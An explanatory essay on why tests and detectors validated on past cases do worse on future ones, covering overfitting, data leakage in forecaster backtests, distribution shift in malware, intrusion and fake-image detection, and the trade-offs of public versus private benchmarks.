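# Why tests validated on past cases fail on future ones, and what changes when the test is public or private

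## What it means for a test to work on past cases

People use tests to answer questions they cannot easily judge case by case, such as whether a file carries malware, whether a patient is likely to die in hospital, or whether a photograph came from an image generator. They normally try a test first on old cases with known answers, and expect a test that scores well to do as well on new ones. It often does worse, and how much worse depends partly on how the cases change and partly on who has been able to read the test.

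Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a neural network to tell real photographs from the output of image-generating networks. They used 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. They then tested the detector on ten other generators and on StyleGAN2, which came out after they had first written the paper. On StyleGAN2 it scored 99.1 in average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real images (100 is perfect, guesswork gets 50). It scored 84.5 on the generator BigGAN and 70.5 on a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures, and did no better than chance on faces altered in Photoshop. The discussion section warns that generated images may not stay this easy to detect. Still, the detector had a strong record on generators that already existed, which is the usual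 starting position for a test.

That network is a *detector*, a rule or model that sorts cases by whether they have some property. Its *training set* is the cases its makers built it from, and its *test set* is the cases they kept out of development and used for scoring. *Validation* is checking a test against cases with known answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure an AI system. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the usual method as splitting the data into a training part and a test part, letting developers do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part.

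The word "validation" is used differently in machine learning and medicine. In machine learning, as Thomas (2017) explains in *How (and why) to create a good validation set*, a validation set is a third portion of the data, used to choose between candidate models. The test set stays untouched until the end, because someone who tries enough candidates will find one that does well on the validation set by luck. In medicine, validation means any evaluation of a prediction model. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) complain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that the term is ill defined and sounds like a seal of approval. A "validated" model has been evaluated, but it may have performed badly.

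### Why a random split does not answer a question about next year

The easiest way to get a test set is to set aside some of the old cases at random. This catches a detector that has merely memorised its training cases, because it will do badly on the ones set aside. But both sets come from the same months, hospitals and image generators, so they share any quirks of the collection. Collins and colleagues say that calling the two sets independent is a misnomer. A random split shows roughly whether the detector would have worked on other cases from the same collection.

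Thomas points out that a random split of daily sales figures lets the model fill in a missing day from the days on either side of it, which is far easier than forecasting next month. A random split of photographs of drivers, some texting and some watching the road, can put pictures of the same driver in both portions of the data. The model can then score well by recognising the person rather than the behaviour.

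*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network for spotting hip fractures in X-rays. On a random split of the data, it scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar traits, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital factors such as scanner model and order priority. So nearly all of the network's apparent skill could have come from circumstances that went along with fractures in that collection. The random split could not reveal this because the same scanners had supplied both parts.

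The obvious fix is a *temporal split*, which means building the test on earlier cases and scoring it only on later ones. Thomas recommends this for any data that records dates. Collins and colleagues advise against it while researchers are still building a model, because they think holding cases back wastes them. They would rather use all the data, estimate by resampling how much the score is inflated, and evaluate the finished model later on new patients. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because clinical datasets are often small, which makes withholding patients more harmful, and Collins and colleagues do think it useful to know whether performance is deteriorating over a study period. A temporal split shows only that a model built on the earlier years worked in the later years of the same data. It doesn't show that the model will work next year, and Van Calster and colleagues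 argue that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated.

### Scoring a detector

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the property that the detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag; the rest are false alarms. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the property, and *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases that don't. Someone responding to an alarm mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the property is.

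Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and give it 10,000 cases:

| Share of cases that are positive | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 positives | 250 of 5,000 negatives | 4,500 / 4,750, about 95% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 positives | 495 of 9,900 negatives | 90 / 585, about 15% |

In general, if *p* is the share of positives, the positive predictive value is

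(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The detector is the same in both rows. When only 1% of cases are positive, false alarms outnumber correct ones because there are so many negatives. For 95% of its alarms to be correct again at the same sensitivity, the detector could raise only about 5 false alarms among the 9,900 negatives, a specificity of 99.95%.

Test sets for detecting fake images often contain equal numbers of real and fake images. Wang and colleagues collected equal numbers of each and assumed the two were equally likely when they calculated accuracy. The photographs people upload on an ordinary day probably include a much smaller share of fakes, so a predictive value calculated from such a test set would be a poor estimate for those uploads, even if the detector worked as well as before.

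Monaghan and colleagues, in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, advise treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes when a disease becomes rarer or more common. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states the assumption behind this advice, that disease status is the only thing affecting the test result. The assumption fails for fake images, because whether the 2019 detector caught a fake depended a good deal on which generator had produced it.

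Both measures also depend on a threshold. Most detectors output a number, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called the c statistic in medical papers) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative. The hip fracture scores above are AUCs. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector gives the higher number to the negative more often than to the positive.

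By this measure, the 2019 detector does much worse on recent images. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran it with its original weights on 10,000 real and AI-generated images from a 2026 detection challenge. They list its published AUC as 1.000, but on the new images it was 0.471. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, it caught 2.9% of the fakes, while flagging images at random at the same rate would catch about 5%. None of the eleven other detectors in their comparison had an AUC above 0.624. Detectors also do poorly on recent fake videos. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports an average AUC for seven detectors of between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. In *DF26* (2026), another collection of recent fake videos, the best detector averages 0.727.

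AUC doesn't measure the harm a badly placed threshold can do. UnivFD, one of the detectors in von Stryk and Keuper's comparison, flagged 0.2% of 9,115 real smartphone photographs as fake when they set its threshold on older fakes. When they set it by the same criterion on the 2026 images, UnivFD flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. At the old threshold it detected almost none of the modern fakes, though anyone who had measured only false alarms would have thought it very safe.

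### What can be public or private

A test can be public in one respect and private in another. If a detector's rule is public, a forger can run a fake through it before posting the fake. Wang and colleagues, who put their code and trained models online, noted that a forger usually needs only one image and can hand-pick one that happens to pass. If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intended it. Publishing the cases used to validate a detector lets outsiders recheck the claimed score, but it also shows a forger which kinds of fake the detector wasn't tested on. A bank might hide its fraud detector's rule and still report a score on a public set of transactions, or a hospital might publish a risk formula but keep the patient records used to check it confidential.

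In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's *content* from its *design*. Content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure that combines the marks into one score. Design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. In a benchmark of school arithmetic, the sums and their answers would be content. The claim that they measure arithmetical reasoning would be design, as would a study comparing the scores with performance on other arithmetical work.

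Truong and colleagues use case studies of the SAT and several AI evaluations to argue that a test's content should be private and its design public. A developer who knows the questions can raise the score without improving the model, whereas one who knows only the design has learned mainly what the model ought to be good at. The scoring rule counts as content, because a developer who knows how the marks combine can focus on the marks that are easiest to gain.

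### Three differences in one fall

Suppose a detector scored *P* on past cases and scores *F* on future ones. Two further scores, which nobody normally observes, help to take the fall apart. Let *A* be the score the same detector would get on fresh cases from the old population. Let *B* be the score it would get on the new population if nobody had reacted to the test. Then

*P* − *F* = (*P* − *A*) + (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *F*).

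This is true by arithmetic, since *A* and *B* cancel.

*P* − *A* is the optimism that comes from fitting the past. Collins and colleagues demonstrate it with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten columns of noise, then scored each model on the patients used to build it. The AUC was 0.815 when they used all the data. When they used small samples, it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815, because the models had fitted the noise.

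*A* − *B* is the effect of changes in the cases, such as newer generators, older patients or a different share of positives. If the score is positive predictive value, the fall from 95% to 15% in the table above comes entirely from such a change, with no optimism and no reaction from anyone.

*B* − *F* measures the response to knowledge of the test. It includes the effect of the forger who screens images against a public detector. It also includes the effect of developers training on a benchmark's questions, if we treat the benchmark as a test whose cases are AI systems. The benchmark's scores distinguished strong models from weak ones until developers began to train for them. Such responses don't require bad intentions. Van Calster and colleagues note that when doctors act on a model's warnings and treat the high-risk patients, they prevent some of the events it predicted, which makes its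 predictions less accurate. The doctors are responding to the test's results rather than its contents, but the effect on the score is similar.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is a precedent for this breakdown. The study rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks and split the fall in accuracy into an adaptivity gap (the effect of tuning models to the test set), a distribution gap (the effect of a change in the images) and random sampling error. It included no term for response because nobody was altering the new photographs to fool the classifiers. Sampling error matters here too, though it is only about one percentage point either way on a test of 10,000 cases.

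Any of the three differences can be negative, for instance if the new cases are easier. Change is also hard to distinguish from response. A new generator may leave fewer traces because its makers wanted better pictures or because they tuned it against public detectors, and the images could look much the same either way.

A single drop in score does not show which difference caused it. If a detector falls from 95 to 75, the 20 points could come from optimism, change, response, or some mixture. The cause matters because the remedies differ. More training cases help against optimism, newer cases help against change, and hiding the test helps only to the extent that somebody was exploiting it. Recht and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate even their adaptivity and distribution gaps for a single model, so they compared many models.

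A change in the cases is the most likely main cause of the 2019 detector's failure. Optimistic results on ProGAN alone would not easily explain it, because the detector also scored 99.1 on a generator that came out later. All the generators in the original collection also shared a basic structure that newer ones need not have. Evidence from video supports the same explanation. In *DF26*, retraining a detector on the output of one recent open-source generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on three commercial ones. But the 2019 detector has been free to download for years, and it is impossible to tell from an AUC of 0.471 whether anybody used it to make better fakes.

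With more information about the cases, researchers can sometimes explain part of a fall in performance. Van Calster and colleagues report on 104 models for predicting cardiovascular disease. The median AUC was 0.76 on the data the developers had used and 0.64 on new patients. The new patients resembled one another more than the old ones did, which made them harder to rank, and adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68. The change in the mix of patients therefore accounts for about a third of the fall, and the adjustment does not explain the rest.

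## Fitting a test too closely to the past

A test can do worse on new cases even when those cases resemble the old ones and nobody outside the team has seen the test. This drop is the optimism, *P* − *A*, in the breakdown above. It tends to grow with the number of choices the designers make while they can see the answers, and they may make many more of these choices than they report.

### What luck can do

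Suppose a team has 20 past cases, ten with some property and ten without, and tries 1,000 rules for telling them apart. None of the rules has any skill, so each has an even chance of being right about each case. Of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, 6,196 contain at least 16 right answers. Each rule therefore has a 0.59% chance of sorting at least 16 cases correctly, and about six of the thousand will do so. On the next 20 cases, each of those six will be right about half the time.

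If the team publishes one of the six rules, readers will see an accuracy of at least 80% and may calculate that a guessing rule would do this well less than 1% of the time. That calculation would be fine if the team had picked the rule before looking at the cases, but it is badly wrong here because the team picked the rule from a thousand for its high score on those cases.

Even when a few of the rules are good, most of those that pass can be worthless. Suppose ten of the thousand sort 70% of cases correctly and the rest guess. Each of the ten has about a 24% chance of getting 16 or more right, so two or three of them should pass, along with about six guessing rules. Roughly seven in ten of the rules that pass are then worthless, for the same reason that most alarms are false when what they detect is rare. On the next 20 cases, the rules that passed should average about 11 right.

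More past cases help a great deal. With 100 balanced cases, the luckiest of 1,000 guessing rules would typically get about 66 right, and the chance that any of them reached 80 is below one in a million. But this only works if the cases are independent of each other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster that simply assumes a winner might do very well on all of them. In a comparison of many forecasters, the one at the top may well have made such a bet and won. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring answers in this way, though it is unclear whether current AI forecasters do anything similar.

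Published predictors of stock returns are open to the same kind of selection, as are models that developers resubmit many times to a leaderboard.

### How outcomes enter the design

Most teams make choices one at a time that are equivalent to writing out a thousand rules, and some of these don't feel like choices about the test.

Setting a threshold can fit a test too closely to the past. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) examines software that looks for intruders by recording which programs on a computer start other programs, open files or contact the network. A model learns what normal activity looks like and gives each running program an anomaly score. Someone then has to set the threshold and choose which of the versions saved during training to use. Using data from the test period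 to make either choice gives the detector information it could not have had before deployment. Some earlier evaluations did this less visibly, by setting the threshold from the full spread of test scores or by assuming that the test data contained attacks.

Guerra and colleagues kept the last days of their data for testing. They chose the model version by how well it ranked attacks from earlier days, and set the threshold at the highest score that any innocent process got on those days. On Theia, a dataset from an exercise that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 2018, their own model, Theseus, had an F1 of 0.251. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, and its best value is 1. To check how much the result depended on the threshold, they then tried other thresholds on the test days. At 0.6 times the original threshold, F1 was 0.623.

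A team that tuned its threshold on those days could have reported 0.623 for the same model. The tuning would also have changed which method ranked higher. A simple list that flags any program whose name and location did not appear in training scored 0.273, which is better than Theseus at the threshold fixed in advance but much worse than Theseus at the lower one. The lower threshold may also be better for future attacks, but results from the days used to choose it cannot establish that. Guerra and colleagues do not measure how much such tuning has inflated published results, so the gap on Theia is only an example of what it could do. Picking the best training run would have a similar effect, since F1 had a standard deviation of 0.186 across five runs that differed only in their random starting point.

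Knowledge of outcomes can also enter a test through the choice of which past cases to include. Guerra and colleagues kept processes in the training days of these datasets even if they later took part in attacks. Removing them might look like ordinary tidying, but nobody could have known on those days which ones to remove, and a process missing from training would look suspiciously new in the test.

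This problem is more serious in sets of forecasting questions. Suppose that in 2025 somebody collects questions asked in 2021 whose answers are now known. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" can be in the collection only if the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster that knows when the test takes place can deduce the answer without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set could be answered this way, and at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers used shortcuts to get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing these faults would lower the performance that earlier studies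 claimed.

Researchers can define the property being tested for after they have seen the results. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) suggests how much this could matter. It studies a detector that reads PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and each year lists twenty topics predicted to grow. A topic is a "champion" if its yearly number of records at least triples within three years and reaches 100, and a "failure" if the number falls by 30% or more. Gracia wrote down nine variants of these definitions before computing any of them. Four are shown below, next to the original. "Chance" is what a random draw from the detector's own candidates would have achieved.

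| Definition of a champion | Champions on the list | Champions by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in three years, at least 100 records | 85 of 120 | 26.7 | 3.2 |
| Doubles instead | 99 of 120 | 32.5 | 3.0 |
| Quadruples instead | 65 of 120 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Triples, at least 200 records | 57 of 120 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Triples in four years | 67 of 100 | 26.9 | 2.5 |

The detector comfortably beats chance under all nine definitions, so its advantage on past lists does not depend on any one of them. But someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could have advertised 99 champions, or five times chance. Gracia says that the original rule came before any measurement, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot check this.

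### Models that worked in one trial and failed in the next

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that does well in one or two datasets will help patients elsewhere, as medical researchers often hope. They used several independent trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models predicted patients' outcomes with high accuracy within the trial they came from, but did no better than chance in the others. Training on pooled trials to predict the one left out did not help. HealthITAnalytics quotes Chekroud as saying that the algorithms "almost always worked first time around", which suggests that a team could easily have stopped there.

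Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, describe the design in more detail but dispute the explanation. The models had to predict whether patients in five trials would have their symptoms in remission after four weeks. One model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weight of weak predictors, with 217 predictors. The other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with 137. When Chekroud and colleagues held out one trial at a time, they had between 1,032 and 1,414 patients to train on. They suspected that the trials were too different from one another, which would mean the failure came from changed cases (*A* − *B*). The trials did differ, with patients averaging about 15 years old in one and nearly 70 in another.

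Hieronymus and colleagues thought the failure might instead be optimism, because the models had too many predictors for so few patients. They pooled the patients from 18 trials of similar drugs and drew both training and test patients from that pool. They started with 33 predictors and added columns of random noise until they had as many predictors as the original models. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for the random forest and from 0.58 to 0.54 for the elastic net, where 0.5 is chance. So useless predictors could have produced a near-total failure without any difference between trials. When they held out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 gave results within the range expected from a random split.

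This makes overfitting a sufficient explanation but does not show that it happened. The original elastic net results are compatible with the simulations both with and without the noise. Pure noise is also a harsh substitute for real measurements, which included blood tests and urinalysis in an earlier analysis of five trials (Chekroud, 2018, *Why Validation Matters*). Hieronymus and colleagues chose their 33 predictors partly because they had looked promising in earlier analyses, so some knowledge of outcomes may have entered their own design. However, their models reached 0.68 on three further trials kept out of training and tuning.

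Other models of antipsychotic response have also kept some predictive power in new patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports balanced accuracies of 63.5% to 65.7% when models built on one group of patients predicted remission in another. Overfitting probably accounts for a good part of the failure that Chekroud and colleagues found, and the predictive power that does carry over in this field looks modest. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, note that researchers in psychiatry rarely examine how a model performs in another clinical setting.

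### Testing a forecaster on events it may have read about

The designers of an AI forecaster may not know which outcomes were in its training data. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which may describe the events it later has to "predict". Researchers still don't want to wait for new events to test such models, so they want to *backtest* them, which means asking for a forecast as of some past date and scoring it against what happened.

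The natural precaution is to use only events after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and do not guarantee that nothing later got in. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in the middle of that month. (It might have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit.)

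Even if a forecaster's web searches are limited to old pages, the results can reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, an association that only became strong in 2021, because the search engine used present-day information to rank the old pages.

Another common check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and to suspect memorisation if it does better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tried this comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data if the stated cutoffs were right. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Their legitimate knowledge had gone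 stale as time passed, which causes the same drop in scores that the check attributes to memorisation.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that more backtest data would not separate forecasting skill from memory. For events before the model's training cutoff, a backtest shows only the model's error after any help from memory. A good forecaster with no leaked answers and a poor forecaster with many can therefore get identical scores.

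A small leak can make a test greatly understate a model's error. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give 40% to an event that happened. Its squared error would be 0.6² = 0.36. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

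To check their methods on a case with a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy that had seen outcomes gained nothing on questions with no planted documents. On questions with 64 planted documents each, its average squared error was 0.063 lower than the other copy's. At that number of documents, leakage lowered the error most on the hardest questions, by 0.128 on the hardest fifth compared with 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

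Zhang and Stadie propose checking for leakage with evidence from outside the backtest. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop at its cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there points to leakage. Another check is to compare the model with one whose forecasts are known to be clean. Using archived forecasts that related models had made before the events, they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. A separate comparison of four leading models, including GPT-5.5, with models that had later cutoffs found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. This is only mildly reassuring, because the smallest jumps the comparison could reliably detect were about 0.05 to 0.11 at best, and the leakage they had planted on purpose produced a jump of 0.052.

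### Predictions sealed in advance

*Prospective validation* means fixing the test and its predictions before the outcomes exist. This removes the main way designers could learn the answers beforehand. Gracia has both retrospective and prospective evidence for the same detector, and is unusually explicit about what each can support.

The retrospective evidence is the detector's record on lists for 2017 to 2022, which had 85 champions and 3 failures in 120 places, compared with 26.7 and 15.1 expected by chance. Gracia developed the detector over months with these outcomes known. To test how well a method could score by luck, Gracia took the rankings from all the methods tried, shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, and kept the best method each time. The best score was never above 47 champions, far below the actual 85. This test addresses the problem of the thousand rules well, but it cannot correct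 for whatever Gracia learned from the real outcomes while deciding what data to read and which topics to consider.

Gracia documents two cases in which known outcomes influenced a test. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the best combination of methods scored 88 champions when chosen using the scores and 82 when chosen without them. A revision of the detector also passed its validation because the check used data up to 2025 for every year, so topics from 2021 were judged using the later decline of COVID-19 research. Without the later data, the revision did far worse than the version it was meant to improve.

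Some of the index's old records were added or revised later, so the records differ slightly from what an observer would have seen at the time. Financial data has the same problem. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer give the original figures.

The prospective evidence consists of six lists of twenty topics. Gracia computed a digital fingerprint of each list, a code that would change if anyone altered the list, and timestamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain. The lists stay closed until they are judged, five in early 2029 and one in early 2030. Four of them test other versions of the detector, so only the fifth and sixth bear directly on the historical result. Gracia sealed the fifth list fifteen months after the date it describes, when some of the growth it was supposed to predict had already happened. The sixth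 is a cleaner test because Gracia sealed it only about three months after its date.

Gracia says that the historical benchmark cannot by itself prove anything about the future, and that a seal proves only that a list existed on a certain date. Gracia will judge the benchmark by the verdicts on the lists, and has fixed in advance how to read them. Twenty places would yield about 14 champions at the historical rate and about 4.5 by chance. If the lists match the historical rate, the benchmark was not optimistic. If they beat chance but fall short of that rate, the benchmark was optimistic. If they do not beat chance, the historical result was an artefact, which Gracia promises to report.

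One list of twenty should be enough to tell 14 champions from 4.5. It will be much less useful for judging whether the benchmark was somewhat optimistic, because the historical lists varied between 12 and 18 champions a year.

Sealing would also be useless if someone could seal a thousand lists and open only those that happened to be right. Gracia guards against this by publishing the fingerprints of all six lists now. The detector's specification and pool of candidates remain secret, and Gracia has a financial interest in the company that sells its lists. Readers can judge a sealed list without seeing inside the detector, but they have to wait until 2029.

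## When new cases differ from old ones

A test can fail even if its designer never saw the outcomes, because the cases themselves may change. Such a change is usually called *distribution shift*, and it corresponds to the difference *A* − *B* in the breakdown above.

### Three ways for cases to change

The mix of cases can change. Suppose malware comes in two families, and a detector catches 90% of one and 30% of the other. If the first family makes up four-fifths of all malware, the detector catches 78% overall. If the proportions reverse, it catches 42%, although it performs as well as before on each family.

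The share of positives can change too. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on MaMaDroid, an Android malware classifier. After training on apps of which 90% were malware, it had an F1 of 0.96 on test apps with the same share. Its F1 was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware, which is closer to what Android users encounter. They varied the share by discarding harmless apps at random, so the drop has the same cause as the one in the earlier table of alarms.

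Finally, the link between the visible features and the property can change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert came from a model by Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than it was in 2019, so the model was raising spurious alerts.

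These changes often occur together. In that hospital, the mix of patients had also changed. Security researchers tend to call any such change over time "concept drift", a term that others use only for a change in the link.

### Testing on later cases

Pendlebury and colleagues argue that a temporal split has to do more than put the dates in order, and they set three conditions for a sound test of a malware detector:

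- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware among the test apps must be close to the share in real use, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

The second condition is easy to break when malware and harmless apps come from different collections. If the malware is older, a classifier can score well by recognising outdated Android functions. MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.65 when the dates of the two groups didn't match and 0.32 when they did.

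To apply the conditions, Pendlebury and colleagues gathered 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, trained on 2014 and tested on each later month. They summarise the monthly scores *f*(1), …, *f*(*N*) as the area under the curve over time:

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

For DREBIN, a classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions, F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation (repeated random splits) but averaged about 0.58 across the months of the two later years. MaMaDroid, another classifier, had a reported F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. With a realistic share of malware, its F1 was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.32 when it was trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones.

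Malware comes in families of near-copies, and a random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training set, much as it put photographs of the same driver into both the training and test sets. In real use, new families keep appearing. The study also left out the roughly 13% of apps that only a few antivirus programs flagged. Those are probably the hardest to classify, so even 0.58 may be too high.

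A temporal split can also mislead about which detector will last. In the 2018 study, a deep-learning classifier held up best, with an average F1 of 0.64. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. The deep-learning classifier was again slightly ahead of DREBIN over the first two years, at 0.64 against 0.61, but over all four years the two were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.50. Someone choosing between them from the first two years of results would have expected an advantage that then disappeared.

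The decline was also uneven. Both classifiers recovered a little after the 28th month, and Kan and colleagues found much less decay in other kinds of file. A detector of malicious PDFs averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, though that may be too short a period for much to change. A detector of malicious Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months. It got worse at the start of 2018, partly because the dataset's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 portion.

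### Later cases and unfamiliar ones

In the Android data, new families arrive as the months pass, so the fall in F1 doesn't show how much harm time does alone. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) provides a way to separate the effect of new families from the effect of time. The study uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic captured over five days, with attacks in six usable families. Each case is a *flow*, a record of the sizes, timings and other features of the packets in one connection.

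Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of innocent flows, then tested it in two ways. In the temporal split, Zaro trained the detector on the earliest 70% of flows in every family and tested it on the latest 30%, so it had already seen every kind of attack. In the other test, Zaro retrained the detector on five of the six families and measured how much of the sixth it caught. The table gives the average over the six families for this second test, with the flows split at random and by time.

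| Detector | Known attacks, random split | Known attacks, later flows | Unseen families, random split | Unseen families, later flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

Testing on later flows lowered detection of known attacks by at most four points, while removing an attack family from training lowered detection by 24 to 74 points on the random split. A fourth detector, a transformer that Zaro ran only on the random split, caught 22.8% of unseen families. The pattern recurred on a second dataset from 2018, where the three detectors in the table caught 83%, 71% and 29% of unseen families.

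The study provides little evidence about ageing over months or years, because its later flows come from the same five days as its earlier ones. Flows from a single attack session can also fall on both sides of the split between earlier and later data. Even so, the share of innocent flows that set off an alarm rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

The averages for unseen families are also rough. One family had only 32 test flows, and the results could depend heavily on which flows were in the training sample. When port scans were left out of training, the random forest caught more than 80% of them in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. XGBoost's average of 40.2% counts all six families equally. Weighting each family by its number of flows raises the average to 70.0%, because the two largest families were easy to catch.

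How much a new attack family differs from past cases depends on which families the detector trained on. All four detectors caught every attack from the DDoS family (floods of traffic from many machines at once) without having trained on it, plausibly because it resembled the DoS family (attacks that overload a service), which was still in training. But when the two neural networks trained on DDoS and not DoS, they caught about 4% of DoS attacks.

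Zaro had first planned to use slightly altered copies of known attacks in place of new ones. The detectors caught at least 90.9% of these copies under realistic limits on the alterations, so anyone relying on the copies would have greatly overestimated how well the detectors catch new families. A high AUC would also have been misleading, since XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at the chosen threshold. Most scans looked more suspicious than the typical innocent flow, but not more suspicious than the most suspicious 1% of innocent flows.

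New cases can also come from an unfamiliar source. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) built a detector for phishing emails sent from hijacked employee accounts. They trained it on email from 52 organisations between April and June 2018, then tested it on email from July to October from the same 52 and from another 40 that they had set aside at random before looking at any data. This design lets researchers compare results on later email from familiar and new organisations. The detector caught 87.3% of the known attacks, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. However, the known attacks include only those that users reported or the detector found, so the percentage doesn't account for any that both missed.

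### Rankings that changed with the test

Detectors can change rank on new cases as well as do worse, and recent tests on AI-generated video give a buyer little reason to expect the best one to stay the best. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* compares how detectors rank on an older public benchmark and on nine newer sets of generated clips. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. UnivFD fell from second place to last of six, and no detector led on all nine generators.

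The correlation of 0.26 is based on only six detectors. With so few, it would have to reach about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the result is compatible with no relation and also with a fairly strong one. For individual generators, the correlation ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. The benchmark therefore gives a buyer no good reason to trust the old ranking, but six detectors are too few to show that the ranking is useless.

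New generators may not be the main reason for the change either. The older scores came from clips made by a generator named LTX, and the new collection also includes LTX clips, possibly from a different version. The six detectors' average AUC was about 0.82 on the older LTX clips and about 0.60 on the new ones. The new clips show wars, disasters and other crises, and each begins from a frame of real footage. The researchers also re-encoded real and generated clips in the same way. Any of these could have removed clues that the detectors relied on in the older benchmark.

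The processing that videos undergo as they spread on social media can defeat a detector. When the researchers simulated this processing, the share of fakes caught by a group of AI models specially trained to detect them fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

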